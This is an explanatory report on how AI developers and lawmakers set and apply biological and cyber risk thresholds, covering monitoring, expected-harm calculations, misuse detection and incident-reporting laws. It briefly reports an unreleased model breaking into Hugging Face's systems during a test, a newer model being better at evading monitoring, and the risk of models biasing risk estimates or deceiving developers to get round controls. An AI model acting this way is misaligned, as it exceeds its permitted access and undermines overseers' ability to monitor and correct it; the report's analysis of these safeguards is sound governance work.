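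The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word) and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers.

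OpenAI had seen the consequences of insufficient monitoring in July, when another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. This missed alarm was especially awkward because OpenAI had based its decision about how closely to monitor the tests on its estimate of the model's ability.

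OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity, so it knew which threshold came next. Its security still wasn't ready when the warning came, and it had to pause work while it caught up. The pause could take the place of a safety buffer because OpenAI had not yet released Astra.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the final determination, the company's first at Critical. Two days after the release, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that Astra was also better at avoiding monitoring. That makes the residual risk harder to judge, because monitoring is one of OpenAI's three main safeguards, alongside alignment and security.

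### Why a biological alarm would run differently

OpenAI compared its handling of Astra with its preparations in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold in biology. In both cases the company acted before it was sure. It confirmed its suspicion about Astra within 25 days, but in biology it treated ChatGPT agent and then GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence that either had crossed the threshold.

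One likely reason is that testers can observe a cyberattack from start to finish on isolated computers and see whether the model found a real flaw and exploited it successfully. A biological threat requires physical work that nobody can safely or lawfully test in full, so a suspicion that a model had reached Critical in biology could remain unresolved for months. A pause that seems bearable for three weeks would be much harder to maintain for that long.

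During development, a model with strong cyber skills could do damage from inside a training run, as the Hugging Face breach showed. A model that knows how to make a pathogen still needs a person or connected laboratory equipment to produce it, so the main worries before release are theft of the model and misuse by staff. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its Critical threshold, even one it doesn't plan to release. However, the isolated environments it built for Astra would address only part of the biological risk.

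### The framework OpenAI promised

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* says most of the existing document dates from 2023, when the upper thresholds were still hypothetical. The new version should bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release, and OpenAI plans to involve outside organisations. The announcement did not mention changes to the biological thresholds or the 2021 baseline.

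It is unclear whether OpenAI had published the new framework by the start of December. Two of its other 2026 documents have different purposes. The Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) published it in May, before the rewrite began. The Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave, and OpenAI updated it on 29 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

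There is also a dispute about who does the assessments. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Two proposals for shared thresholds

On 30 November, OpenAI and the head of Anthropic separately proposed common thresholds for the whole industry. Each company had found that being cautious put it at a disadvantage when competitors were less so. OpenAI had again paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it cited the competitive disadvantage as an argument for common standards.

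OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The first threshold would concern monitorability, or how reliably developers can follow what a model is doing.

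To compare models, OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub> to the token that actually came next at each of *N* points in a text, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>).

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it a quarter has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. The measure is hard to saturate and requires no dangerous questions. But developers can only compare models if they use the same text and adjust for differences in how the models split it into tokens.

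Perplexity would also be a poor warning sign for biological weapons. Suppose a model's average loss, the exponent in the formula, is 1.0, and one token in a thousand comes from hazardous virology. If the developer removes that material from the training data and the loss on those tokens doubles, the average loss rises to 1.001 and perplexity rises only from 2.718 to 2.721. The two versions would have almost the same perplexity, although one contains far less information about hazardous virology. Any shared biological threshold would have to depend on the "other tests" in OpenAI's proposal.

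Dario Amodei has proposed legislation under which government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models in biology, cybersecurity and other areas, and regulators could block a release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would have a qualified agency set capability thresholds, beyond which developers could not train or deploy a model without matching improvements in safety. Companies with a product to sell would then no longer choose the thresholds. However, Amodei proposed no specific values, so the agency would have to work out where to set them, a problem the companies have not solved.

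In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers need to slow down enough to develop AI safely, but that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

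Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic could verify the delay, because the company is the only source for both the old and new dates. It adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a stock-market filing on 26 October. The filing makes it more likely that the delay is real, since a false statement in it would carry legal risk, but it does not show what would have been ready in November. Thezvi objects more broadly, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei asserts that careful work can make the risks very small but does little to argue for it.

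### A baseline that moves with the models

Even when developers agree on a threshold, whether a model crosses it depends on what its help is compared with. OpenAI compares it with the tools of 2021, while Reflection uses comparable open-weight models. In November 2026, Reflection rated the risk of Beam, its first open-weight model, as "Limited", which its framework defines as not materially shifting the balance between attackers and defenders or expanding the threats relative to those models.

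This approach can go wrong. Suppose novices working without a model average 20 points out of 100 when they write harmless stand-ins for an attack plan. A developer raises the alarm if a new model increases that average by at least 10 points.

| | Average score | Gain over the previous model | Gain over no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 20 | – | – |
| Model A | 27 | 7 | 7 |
| Model B | 35 | 8 | 15 |
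| Model C | 42 | 7 | 22 |
| Model D | 50 | 8 | 30 |
| Model E | 58 | 8 | 38 |
| Model F | 65 | 7 | 45 |

Model B triggers the warning when models are compared with a fixed baseline, but no model triggers it when each is compared with the previous one. This is true even of model F, whose increase over the fixed baseline is more than four times the threshold.

Frequent releases make the problem worse. If scores rise by 2 points a month, a developer who releases a model every six months will see 12-point steps and raise the alarm, but one who releases monthly will see only 2-point steps. Smaller steps are also harder for a trial to detect.

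In Reflection's own trial, twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and no group worked without a model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives average scores of 0.4 for the Beam group and 6.6 for the Kimi K3 group. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's total.

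This is weak evidence that Beam helps novices less than Kimi K3 does. It cannot show how much either model adds to the internet, because no participants used the internet alone. The many zeros suggest that most novices would make no progress in five hours, but the score of 56 deserves more attention than the average. If one user in a sample of ten does that well, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true proportion is about 0.3 to 45 per cent. Reflection says it is in the early stages of wet-lab trials for more capable models.

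### The case for measuring marginal risk

There is still a sensible argument for Reflection's approach. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects nobody and deprives researchers and businesses of a useful tool. Reflection also argues that open models let outsiders find weaknesses and make AI safer. In the invented series, a seventh model no better than model F would be 45 points above the fixed baseline, but releasing it would give attackers no new capability.

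Reflection could also point to Beam's refusals. On a SecureBio test of 398 high-risk biological requests, Beam refused 64.6 per cent. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1 per cent and GPT-OSS-120B 61.3 per cent, while the other ten models refused at most 35.9 per cent. Users can remove these refusals, but an unmodified Beam gives less help with such requests than most of the alternatives.

The argument works only if the comparison covers everything that matters to an attacker, including cost. Reflection says Beam needs a quarter to a third of the computing power that many models of its class use to produce answers. A model with ordinary knowledge could therefore give more people access to existing abilities, and a question set would not detect this.

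Someone also needs to have tested the comparison model against a fixed baseline. Showing that Beam is no more dangerous than Kimi K3 is reassuring only if Kimi K3 is safe, or if no one can now control the harm from its release. Developers could report both comparisons. The gain over other available models helps in judging whether one more release would do harm. Governments and laboratory suppliers can use the gain over a fixed baseline to judge how much total risk they have to prepare for.

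### How long a warning lasts

A developer's safeguards on a closed model don't protect against misuse of an equally capable open-weight model from another company. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models match the general ability of the best closed models after about four months. This lag gives a rough idea of how long society has to act on a warning.

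Let *h* be the months between the end of a closed model's training and its release, *l* the lag from that release to a comparable open-weight model, and *d* the months after training that testers need to recognise the danger. The warning then comes

*W* = *h* + *l* − *d*

months before the open-weight model. If testers recognise the danger immediately and the developer releases the model at once, *W* is four months. Tech Trenches reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. With an immediate warning, a delay of that length would double the time to eight months, provided the company told others what it had found. But Active Site's laboratory trial took almost eight months from its first session to publication. If a developer released a model at once and waited for a trial like that, the warning would come four months after the open-weight model.

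Open-weight models' lag in general ability may not match their lag in biology. Beam ranked first of 13 models on the human pathogen test, joint third on virology, eighth on molecular biology and eleventh on a computer-based DNA design task. If a model's rank varies this much within biology, an index that mostly reflects other subjects cannot accurately predict when open-weight models will acquire a particular dangerous skill.

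The lag could be longer if open-weight developers removed hazardous biology from their training data. Reflection filtered Beam's data for personal information and sexual content, but deferred filtering for specific harms until future models. The lag could also be shorter, because a developer can train a model heavily on biology without matching the best closed models in mathematics or programming.

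For an attacker, the relevant comparison is with the closed models that the public can use. Anthropic restricts what Fable will do in biology, so an open-weight model that has less knowledge but rarely refuses requests might already be more helpful for making a weapon. The lag would then be zero, even if the open-weight model were months behind on every general test.

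## 2026: deriving thresholds from expected harm

Developers describe their capability thresholds in words and judge for themselves whether a phrase such as "significantly help" fits their latest model. They could instead start from an acceptable level of additional harm and calculate how capable a model can become before it would cause more than that.

Other industries already set limits on acceptable risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper that recommended doing the same for AI, cites the US aviation rule that failures bad enough to prevent a safe landing should occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. If developers measured every danger in the same unit, such as expected deaths, they would be less likely to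 unknowingly accept more risk from biology than from cyberattacks. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, so the paper recommends that developers use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on those thresholds.

Developers' policies contain little of this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. Every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm it would accept. The policies often used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. A developer that adopted the best practices of all 12 would have scored only 39 per cent on risk analysis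 and evaluation, compared with 75 per cent on governance.

The grades measure what a policy commits a company to, not what the company does. Three of the six graders also helped write the main proposal for calculating AI risk, so they have a stake in the method they found missing from the policies. A developer that considers such calculations worthless would lose marks even if its safeguards were excellent. The finding about vague wording does not depend on the graders' preferences, because anyone can check it against the policies.

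### The formula

Anterola and colleagues set out in July 2026 to replace the developers' differing descriptions with one calculation. They use expected harm, which is the average harm per year that someone would predict after weighing each outcome by its probability. For one kind of attack, the additional harm from a model is

*s* × (*N*<sub>1</sub>*P*<sub>1</sub>*H*<sub>1</sub> − *N*<sub>0</sub>*P*<sub>0</sub>*H*<sub>0</sub>).

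*N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *H* is the average harm from a success, which for biology means casualties. The first product describes the world with the model, and the second describes the world without AI. The multiplier *s* depends on how the developer releases the model. It is 1 if the public can use the model on the developer's servers, lower if only vetted customers can, and possibly higher than 1 for an open-weight model. The total is the sum over all kinds of attack.

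A model could increase harm in three ways: more people might try, more of them might succeed, or each success might do more damage. Uplift trials measure at most part of the second.

Anterola and colleagues give no values for *N* or *H* in biology, so they cannot yet calculate expected casualties. For cyberattacks, they set *s* at 2 for open-weight models and between 0.001 and 0.09 for access limited to vetted customers. The 0.09 is for state attackers, who can pose as legitimate customers more easily than novices can. These values are assumptions, and replacing them with measurements would require independent audits of a developer's safeguards.

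### Multiplying the stages

The probability of success is the product of the probabilities for the separate stages:

*P* = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*k*</sub>.

Each *p* is the probability that an attacker who has completed all the earlier stages will complete that one. If estimators keep to this definition, the multiplication is exact, even when success at one stage makes success at the next more likely.

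Multiplying the chances of success at each stage gives the wrong overall rate if the estimators imagine an average attacker at each one. Suppose half of all attackers have a 90 per cent chance at each of six stages and the other half have a 10 per cent chance. The average at each stage is 50 per cent, and 0.5<sup>6</sup> is about 1.6 per cent. But the skilled half succeed about 53 per cent of the time, so the overall rate is about 27 per cent, 17 times as high. Anterola and colleagues try to avoid this error by estimating each stage separately for attackers with different levels of skill.

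At some stages an attacker has a choice of routes. If two independent routes have probabilities *p* and *q*, the attacker fails only if both fail, so the probability of completing the stage is

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

If two independent routes each have a 0.2 probability of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.36, so an estimate that includes only one of them is too low. The second route adds less if both tend to fail for the same reason, such as the attacker's lack of skill.

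The table shows an invented example with six unnamed stages. The model helps with the first and third.

| Stage | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All six | 0.0006 | 0.00216 |

### Relative and absolute thresholds

In this example the model makes success 3.6 times as likely, which would trigger an alarm set at twice the baseline, even though about 998 in 1,000 attempts would still fail. The chance of success rises by only 0.16 percentage points, so it would not trigger an alarm set at a rise of one percentage point.

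A model can also cross an absolute threshold without crossing a relative one. Suppose a more skilled group of attackers has a 5 per cent chance of success, and a model raises it to 8 per cent. The ratio is only 1.6, too low to trigger the relative alarm, but the rise of three percentage points is about 19 times as large as in the first example. If both groups made the same number of attempts, the second would carry out far more additional attacks.

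*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks is much worse than a 5 per cent increase in deaths from shark attacks.

Absolute thresholds are not always more lenient. Suppose people make ten attempts a year and each success kills 10,000. In the six-stage example, opening the model to the public would raise expected deaths from 60 to 216 a year, even though almost all attempts would still fail. If society accepted at most ten additional deaths a year, safeguards would have to bring *s* down to 10/156, or about 0.064, which means removing about 94 per cent of the added risk.

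The relative measure is easier to estimate than the absolute one, although it is less informative about harm. The ratio of 3.6 depends only on the two stages that the model changes, since the other four cancel out. An absolute estimate requires all six probabilities, the number of attempts and the harm from each success.

### Asking experts for the probabilities

Most of these numbers have to come from expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' estimates. (It is unrelated to the elicitation of a model's abilities during a test.) Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a procedure with six steps:

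1. Choose attack scenarios that represent the wider danger.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities without AI.
4. Choose tests that indicate how capable a model is.
5. Ask experts how the quantities would change at different levels of capability.
6. Combine the answers into an estimate of the overall risk.

The fifth step connects test scores to danger. Experts look at a benchmark task and consider a hypothetical model that succeeds at it more than nine times out of ten but usually fails at anything harder. They then estimate, for example, how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete a given stage. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve that relates test results to probabilities. When a new model comes out, the developer can run the test and read the estimate off the curve without assembling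 another panel.

For each question, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. They answer alone, then discuss their reasons and revise their answers, which the organisers combine. A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work. The organisers then run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges and calculates the resulting risk. This produces a distribution of possible risks instead of one figure.

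Murray and colleagues developed the method mainly on cyberattacks. To test whether an expert reviewer would notice bad numbers, they showed a cybersecurity specialist 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and the specialist objected to all three. That is encouraging, but the result comes from one person in a field with plenty of recorded incidents.

Active Site's laboratory trial in biology provides a rougher check. Before the trial, Active Site surveyed specialists and forecasters, who overestimated the success rate of novices with models by a factor of about five. However, the ratio they predicted between the groups, 2.25, was within the trial's wide confidence interval.

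Suitable experts are scarce, so Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five different cybersecurity specialists. Its estimates closely followed those of one of two human groups. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper based partly on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn that this is circular because the estimator is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. A more capable model might also bias its answers strategically.

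### The proposed floor

Anterola and colleagues use this method to outline a minimum threshold that all developers would share and any could make stricter. They focus on mass-casualty attacks, with death tolls far above the 50 specified in California's law on frontier AI. For biology, the threshold would correspond to Anthropic's CB-1, OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's CBRN uplift level 1.

The floor would trigger if the model's uplift in the overall chance of success exceeded a preregistered ratio at the 90th percentile of the simulations. With a ratio of 2, an example taken from Anthropic's trials, it would trigger if more than one simulation in ten showed the chance of success at least doubling. The uplift would also have to be concentrated at acquisition, formulation and delivery, the three bottleneck stages that depend least on information.

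Because the test uses the 90th percentile, greater uncertainty makes the floor more likely to trigger. Suppose experts' middle estimate is that a model multiplies the chance of success by 1.2 at each of two bottleneck stages, or 1.44 overall. If their 90 per cent range for each stage is 0.73 to 1.97, the 90th percentile of the combined uplift is about 2.5 and the floor triggers. If better evidence narrows each range to between 0.94 and 1.54, the 90th percentile falls to about 1.9 and the floor does not trigger, although the middle estimate is the same. (These figures assume independent, log-normal uncertainty.) Developers therefore benefit from better measurements, as they do under Anthropic's "cannot rule out" standard.

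The restriction to bottlenecks is harder to defend. If stages 2, 4 and 5 in the six-stage example are the bottlenecks, the floor does not trigger despite the 3.6-fold uplift, because all the help came at other stages. Anterola and colleagues argue that further gains at stages that depend mostly on information leave the chance of success unchanged. But their formula multiplies the stage probabilities, so doubling any one of them doubles the chance of success. Their argument therefore holds only if those stages have no room left to improve.

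A better argument is that help outside the bottlenecks can raise the probability of success only to a low level. Even perfect help with stages 1 and 3 would raise it to only 0.4 per cent, while raising all three bottlenecks from 0.2 to 0.6 would bring it to 1.6 per cent. But this argument concerns absolute probability, and the floor uses a ratio. An absolute threshold would account for this limit without a separate rule about where the help occurs.

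### Why nobody can apply it yet

Anterola and colleagues call their floor a "target specification" because nobody has published the stage-by-stage estimates it requires. Those estimates must be anchored to a test, which Murray and colleagues say should be unsaturated, widely accepted by researchers and relevant to the danger. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that meets the first two conditions and also covers every stage. The Virology Capabilities Test meets those two conditions but doesn't cover every stage. Anthropic's uplift trials cover more of the process, but outsiders cannot repeat them. None of the candidates specifically measures help with delivery.

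Cybersecurity is much further ahead. On one isolated test network, an attack takes 32 steps, and testers can count how often a model completes all of them. Claude Opus 4.6 never did so in ten attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten. Anterola and colleagues could therefore propose a cyber floor that testers can apply now, set at the point where a model first completes the whole attack.

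There are also almost no past cases for calibrating the biological estimates. In cybersecurity, an estimate can be checked against records of breaches and losses. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that estimates of the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success all depend on judgement. RAND's 2023 trial does not supply the missing data because its judges scored whole plans, not the probability of completing each stage. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the problem for the EU's AI Act. SaferAI, the organisation behind Murray and colleagues' method, is in charge of the risk modelling.

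Even good estimates would need regular revision. Anterola and colleagues expect biological design tools and laboratory automation to ease the physical bottlenecks, so a probability of 0.2 may soon change.

### False precision

A calculation with six probabilities may be no more accurate than the word "significant", though it looks more rigorous. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants had doubts about adding detail when data are poor, because it can create "a false sense of accuracy". If all six estimates in the example were wrong by a factor of 1.5 in the same direction, the product would be wrong by a factor of 1.5<sup>6</sup>, or about 11. The baseline of 0.0006 could then be anything from about 0.00005 to 0.007. Errors in the same direction are quite likely when the same people estimate every stage.

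The cyber calculation has this problem even though it draws on far more data. Anterola and colleagues put the additional harm from a publicly available model as capable as Mythos Preview at $67.90 billion a year. That figure scales with an estimate of global cybercrime whose 90 per cent confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For one type of attack, they also estimated the same probability in two ways and got 0.60 and 0.084.

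Murray and colleagues reply that numerical predictions can be proved wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and no increase follows, its builders know they have to revise it, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage is hard to refute. This argument is good when applied to cybercrime, which happens constantly, but much weaker when applied to biological weapons. With ten attempts a year in the six-stage example, the chance of a decade without a successful attack is 94 per cent without the model and 81 per cent with it, so such a decade would be little evidence of whether the model had been dangerous.

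A better defence does not depend on waiting for attacks. Jackson and colleagues point out that building a risk model clarifies assumptions and exposes missing evidence even before anyone fills in the numbers. Readers can see the sevenfold discrepancy in the cyber calculation because Anterola and colleagues published both figures and said they could not explain it away. A critic can also replace a disputed probability and check whether the conclusion still holds, which is impossible with a threshold like "meaningful assistance". Controlled trials can check the estimates for single stages, though not the whole product.

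Developers could also use broad bands instead of exact probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of the UK's National Risk Register, which sorts dangers into categories of likelihood and impact. Bands better reflect weak evidence but can hide large changes. If one band ran from 0.001 to 0.01, a ninefold increase from 0.0011 to 0.0099 would not change the band.

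A developer can choose convenient inputs whatever the format. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* acknowledges that a limit on risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and suggests having different assessors estimate different stages. That would make it harder for anyone to manipulate the total. But assessors who see only one stage may be more likely to imagine an average attacker, the mistake that produced the 17-fold error above. They would need clear instructions about which attackers have reached their stage.

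These calculations are useful now for deciding which stage to study next and for showing where two experts disagree. They are too uncertain to be the only basis for deciding whether a developer may release a model. They also don't establish how much harm is acceptable, and existing practice gives little guidance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites limits on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people, which range from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The paper considers regulators, not companies, the most legitimate people to choose a limit for AI.

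## 2025 and 2026: monitoring of use, reporting duties and outside checks

Calculating expected harm requires an estimate of how many people try to make a weapon, and nobody has a good one for biology. A developer that runs a model on its own servers has some evidence, because it can see what users ask for. Monitoring after release can therefore supplement pre-release tests of a model's capabilities by giving warning of what people are trying to do with it.

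### How developers watch for misuse

Developers look for misuse in single requests, account activity over time, and information from outside. Classifiers such as those Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 check each request and answer. Developers also run slower reviews to find patterns across many conversations, because a harmful project can consist of steps that each seem harmless. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists staff, users, regulators and the press as possible sources of a first report.

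Google DeepMind has a team that investigates suspicious activity, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic run trusted-access programmes, in which they vet users before giving them more advanced abilities. Vetting makes monitoring easier, because a question about a dangerous virus is less alarming from a known vaccine laboratory than from an anonymous new account.

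Real attackers are so rare that most alerts will be false. Suppose a developer screens 10 million conversations about biology a month, and ten of them come from people working on a weapon. A classifier catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless conversations. It produces about 10,000 alerts, of which nine are real. If a second check of each account's history keeps eight of the nine and clears 99 per cent of the others, human reviewers have about 108 cases to read, and roughly one in 13 is real.

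A monitor that finds nothing also provides some evidence, but only if the developer knows how much it misses. If serious attempts occur at random and the monitor detects a fraction *d* of them, a year without a detection gives a 95 per cent upper limit of about

*N* = 3/*d*

attempts a year. A monitor that detects half of all attempts would rule out more than six, and one that detects a tenth would rule out only more than 30. Developers can estimate *d* by paying people to play the attacker, though real attackers may behave differently.

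### Anthropic's five biology cases

The most detailed public account of such monitoring is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September. It covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes five cases from biology. All five involved working scientists who had hidden their location to use Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, and did not claim that the scientists intended harm.

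| Research | What happened |
|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity | The classifier blocked the requests, but Claude later helped to edit papers from the same research |
| How an influenza virus adapts to mammals | The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with weaker models that had fewer safeguards |
| Genes that help a family of viruses evade immunity | Claude Opus 5 drafted a grant application in about an hour, and no classifier stopped it |
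| A collection of venom molecules and a program to design new ones | The work went ahead largely unblocked |
| Redesigning toxins by computer | The work went ahead largely unblocked |

Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reported the disclosure as a story of blocked attempts. That fits the start of the first case, but investigations uncovered most of the others after Claude had already helped. Anthropic says its classifier allowed the venom and toxin work by design. The classifier is meant to keep novices from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these users were experts studying new compounds that might become medicines.

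In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 under its ordinary protections despite borderline virology scores. The researcher in the influenza case used Sonnet 4 and then the small model Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the models gave limited, mostly clerical help, which would support its decision about Sonnet 4. But this is the company's own judgement, and Anthropic had no comparison with the same researcher working without a model.

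In the first case, Anthropic found that the blocked requests came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists, and it banned the associated accounts in May. The platform's operator was back within days. The platform also began sending biology requests to other companies' more permissive models, which could have answered requests that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic shared its findings with the affected developers and with governments, who could not otherwise have seen the whole pattern.

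### Evidence of intent and evidence of capability

Monitoring shows more about what people want from a model than about what it can do for them. When a request is blocked, there is no answer to assess. When the model answers, the developer seldom learns whether the advice worked in a laboratory or whether the user could have managed without it. Uplift trials have the opposite weakness because they measure how much a model helps volunteers who have no wish to hurt anyone.

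Anthropic says that it cannot reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work with both peaceful and harmful uses. The user may sometimes not know the work's purpose either. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

Anthropic treats attempts to hide as a warning sign, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone who uses Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it has to hide their location, whatever they are working on. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The subject of the research, the institution behind it and vague descriptions of dangerous materials are better reasons for suspicion.

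Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, welcomed the monitoring and said that Anthropic's team seemed to be acting responsibly, if the company's account was accurate. According to Enikos, a Greek news site summarising a New York Times analysis, Endy also thought that models such as Claude had so far had a relatively limited effect on biological risk. The five cases fit that view, because they show that people with laboratories and dangerous materials want to use the best American models, but not that the models helped any of them make progress.

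OpenAI also bans accounts and has published reports on misuse since February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted more than 40 networks of users, but the cases it described were mainly scams, covert influence operations and hacking. Readers can learn little from these cases about how often people ask for help with biological weapons. Neither company publishes the figures that would show this, such as how many accounts it banned for weapons-related requests and how many conversations it screened.

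### What nobody sees after a download

A developer that releases an open-weight model gives up most of this evidence. It may know how many times people have downloaded the files, but it cannot read the requests they make on their own computers. It also cannot ban their accounts or add a classifier later. In the formula above, *d* is zero for private use, so a year without a detection rules out nothing. A hosting company could monitor customers who use the model through its service, but a user with something to hide can run the model privately.

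One of Anthropic's cases from another field shows the limits of banning an account. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account and stopped further design work, but the ban did not affect the system already in use because it ran on local models.

Monitoring closed models also becomes less informative as open-weight models catch up, which takes about four months for general ability. If suspicious requests to Claude or ChatGPT fall, fewer people may be trying, or the most careful ones may have moved to a model that nobody monitors. A developer of closed models cannot tell which from its own records. Outside research helps a little. The Irish Times reported on a University of Cambridge study that found Boko Haram militants using tools from five AI companies, partly to design explosives. Each company could have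 seen only the activity on its own tools.

### Who must be told

Until 2025, a developer that discovered a danger decided for itself whom to tell. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which closely resembles it after amendments, takes effect a year later. In the European Union, a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their mandatory duties under the AI Act. Illinois has also taken up the subject in SB 315.

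| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Harm that counts | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Much the same as in California | "Systemic risk", with no fixed number of casualties |
| Testing | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Much the same as in California | Assess each model before release, usually with independent evaluators |
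| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or injury is imminent | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |

California law requires developers to disclose whether and how they assess catastrophic risks but sets no particular standards for the assessments, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The law does not specify which tests a developer must run or what score is too high, so a company can comply while using a weak test if it describes the test honestly. Large developers must also describe any third-party involvement in their assessments, and can include these disclosures in a system card, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

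SB 53 specifies what a model should be compared with, a question developers have left open. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that a risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore compare its model with a textbook, but not with a competitor's chatbot. Reflection's argument that its Beam model adds little beyond other open-weight models would not meet this test, although a comparison with the internet might.

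The incident reports are less useful as an early warning. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of incident: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Only the last kind can arise before anyone is hurt, and it concerns the model's behaviour, not a user's. A test showing that a model could guide a novice to a weapon would not count as an incident, and neither would Anthropic's five biology cases, since nobody had come to harm in them.

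Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to a California Legislature analysis. A company that found a dangerous ability the day after sending a summary might therefore not report it for three months. It would have to publish its assessment when it released the model, but the public would have access by then.

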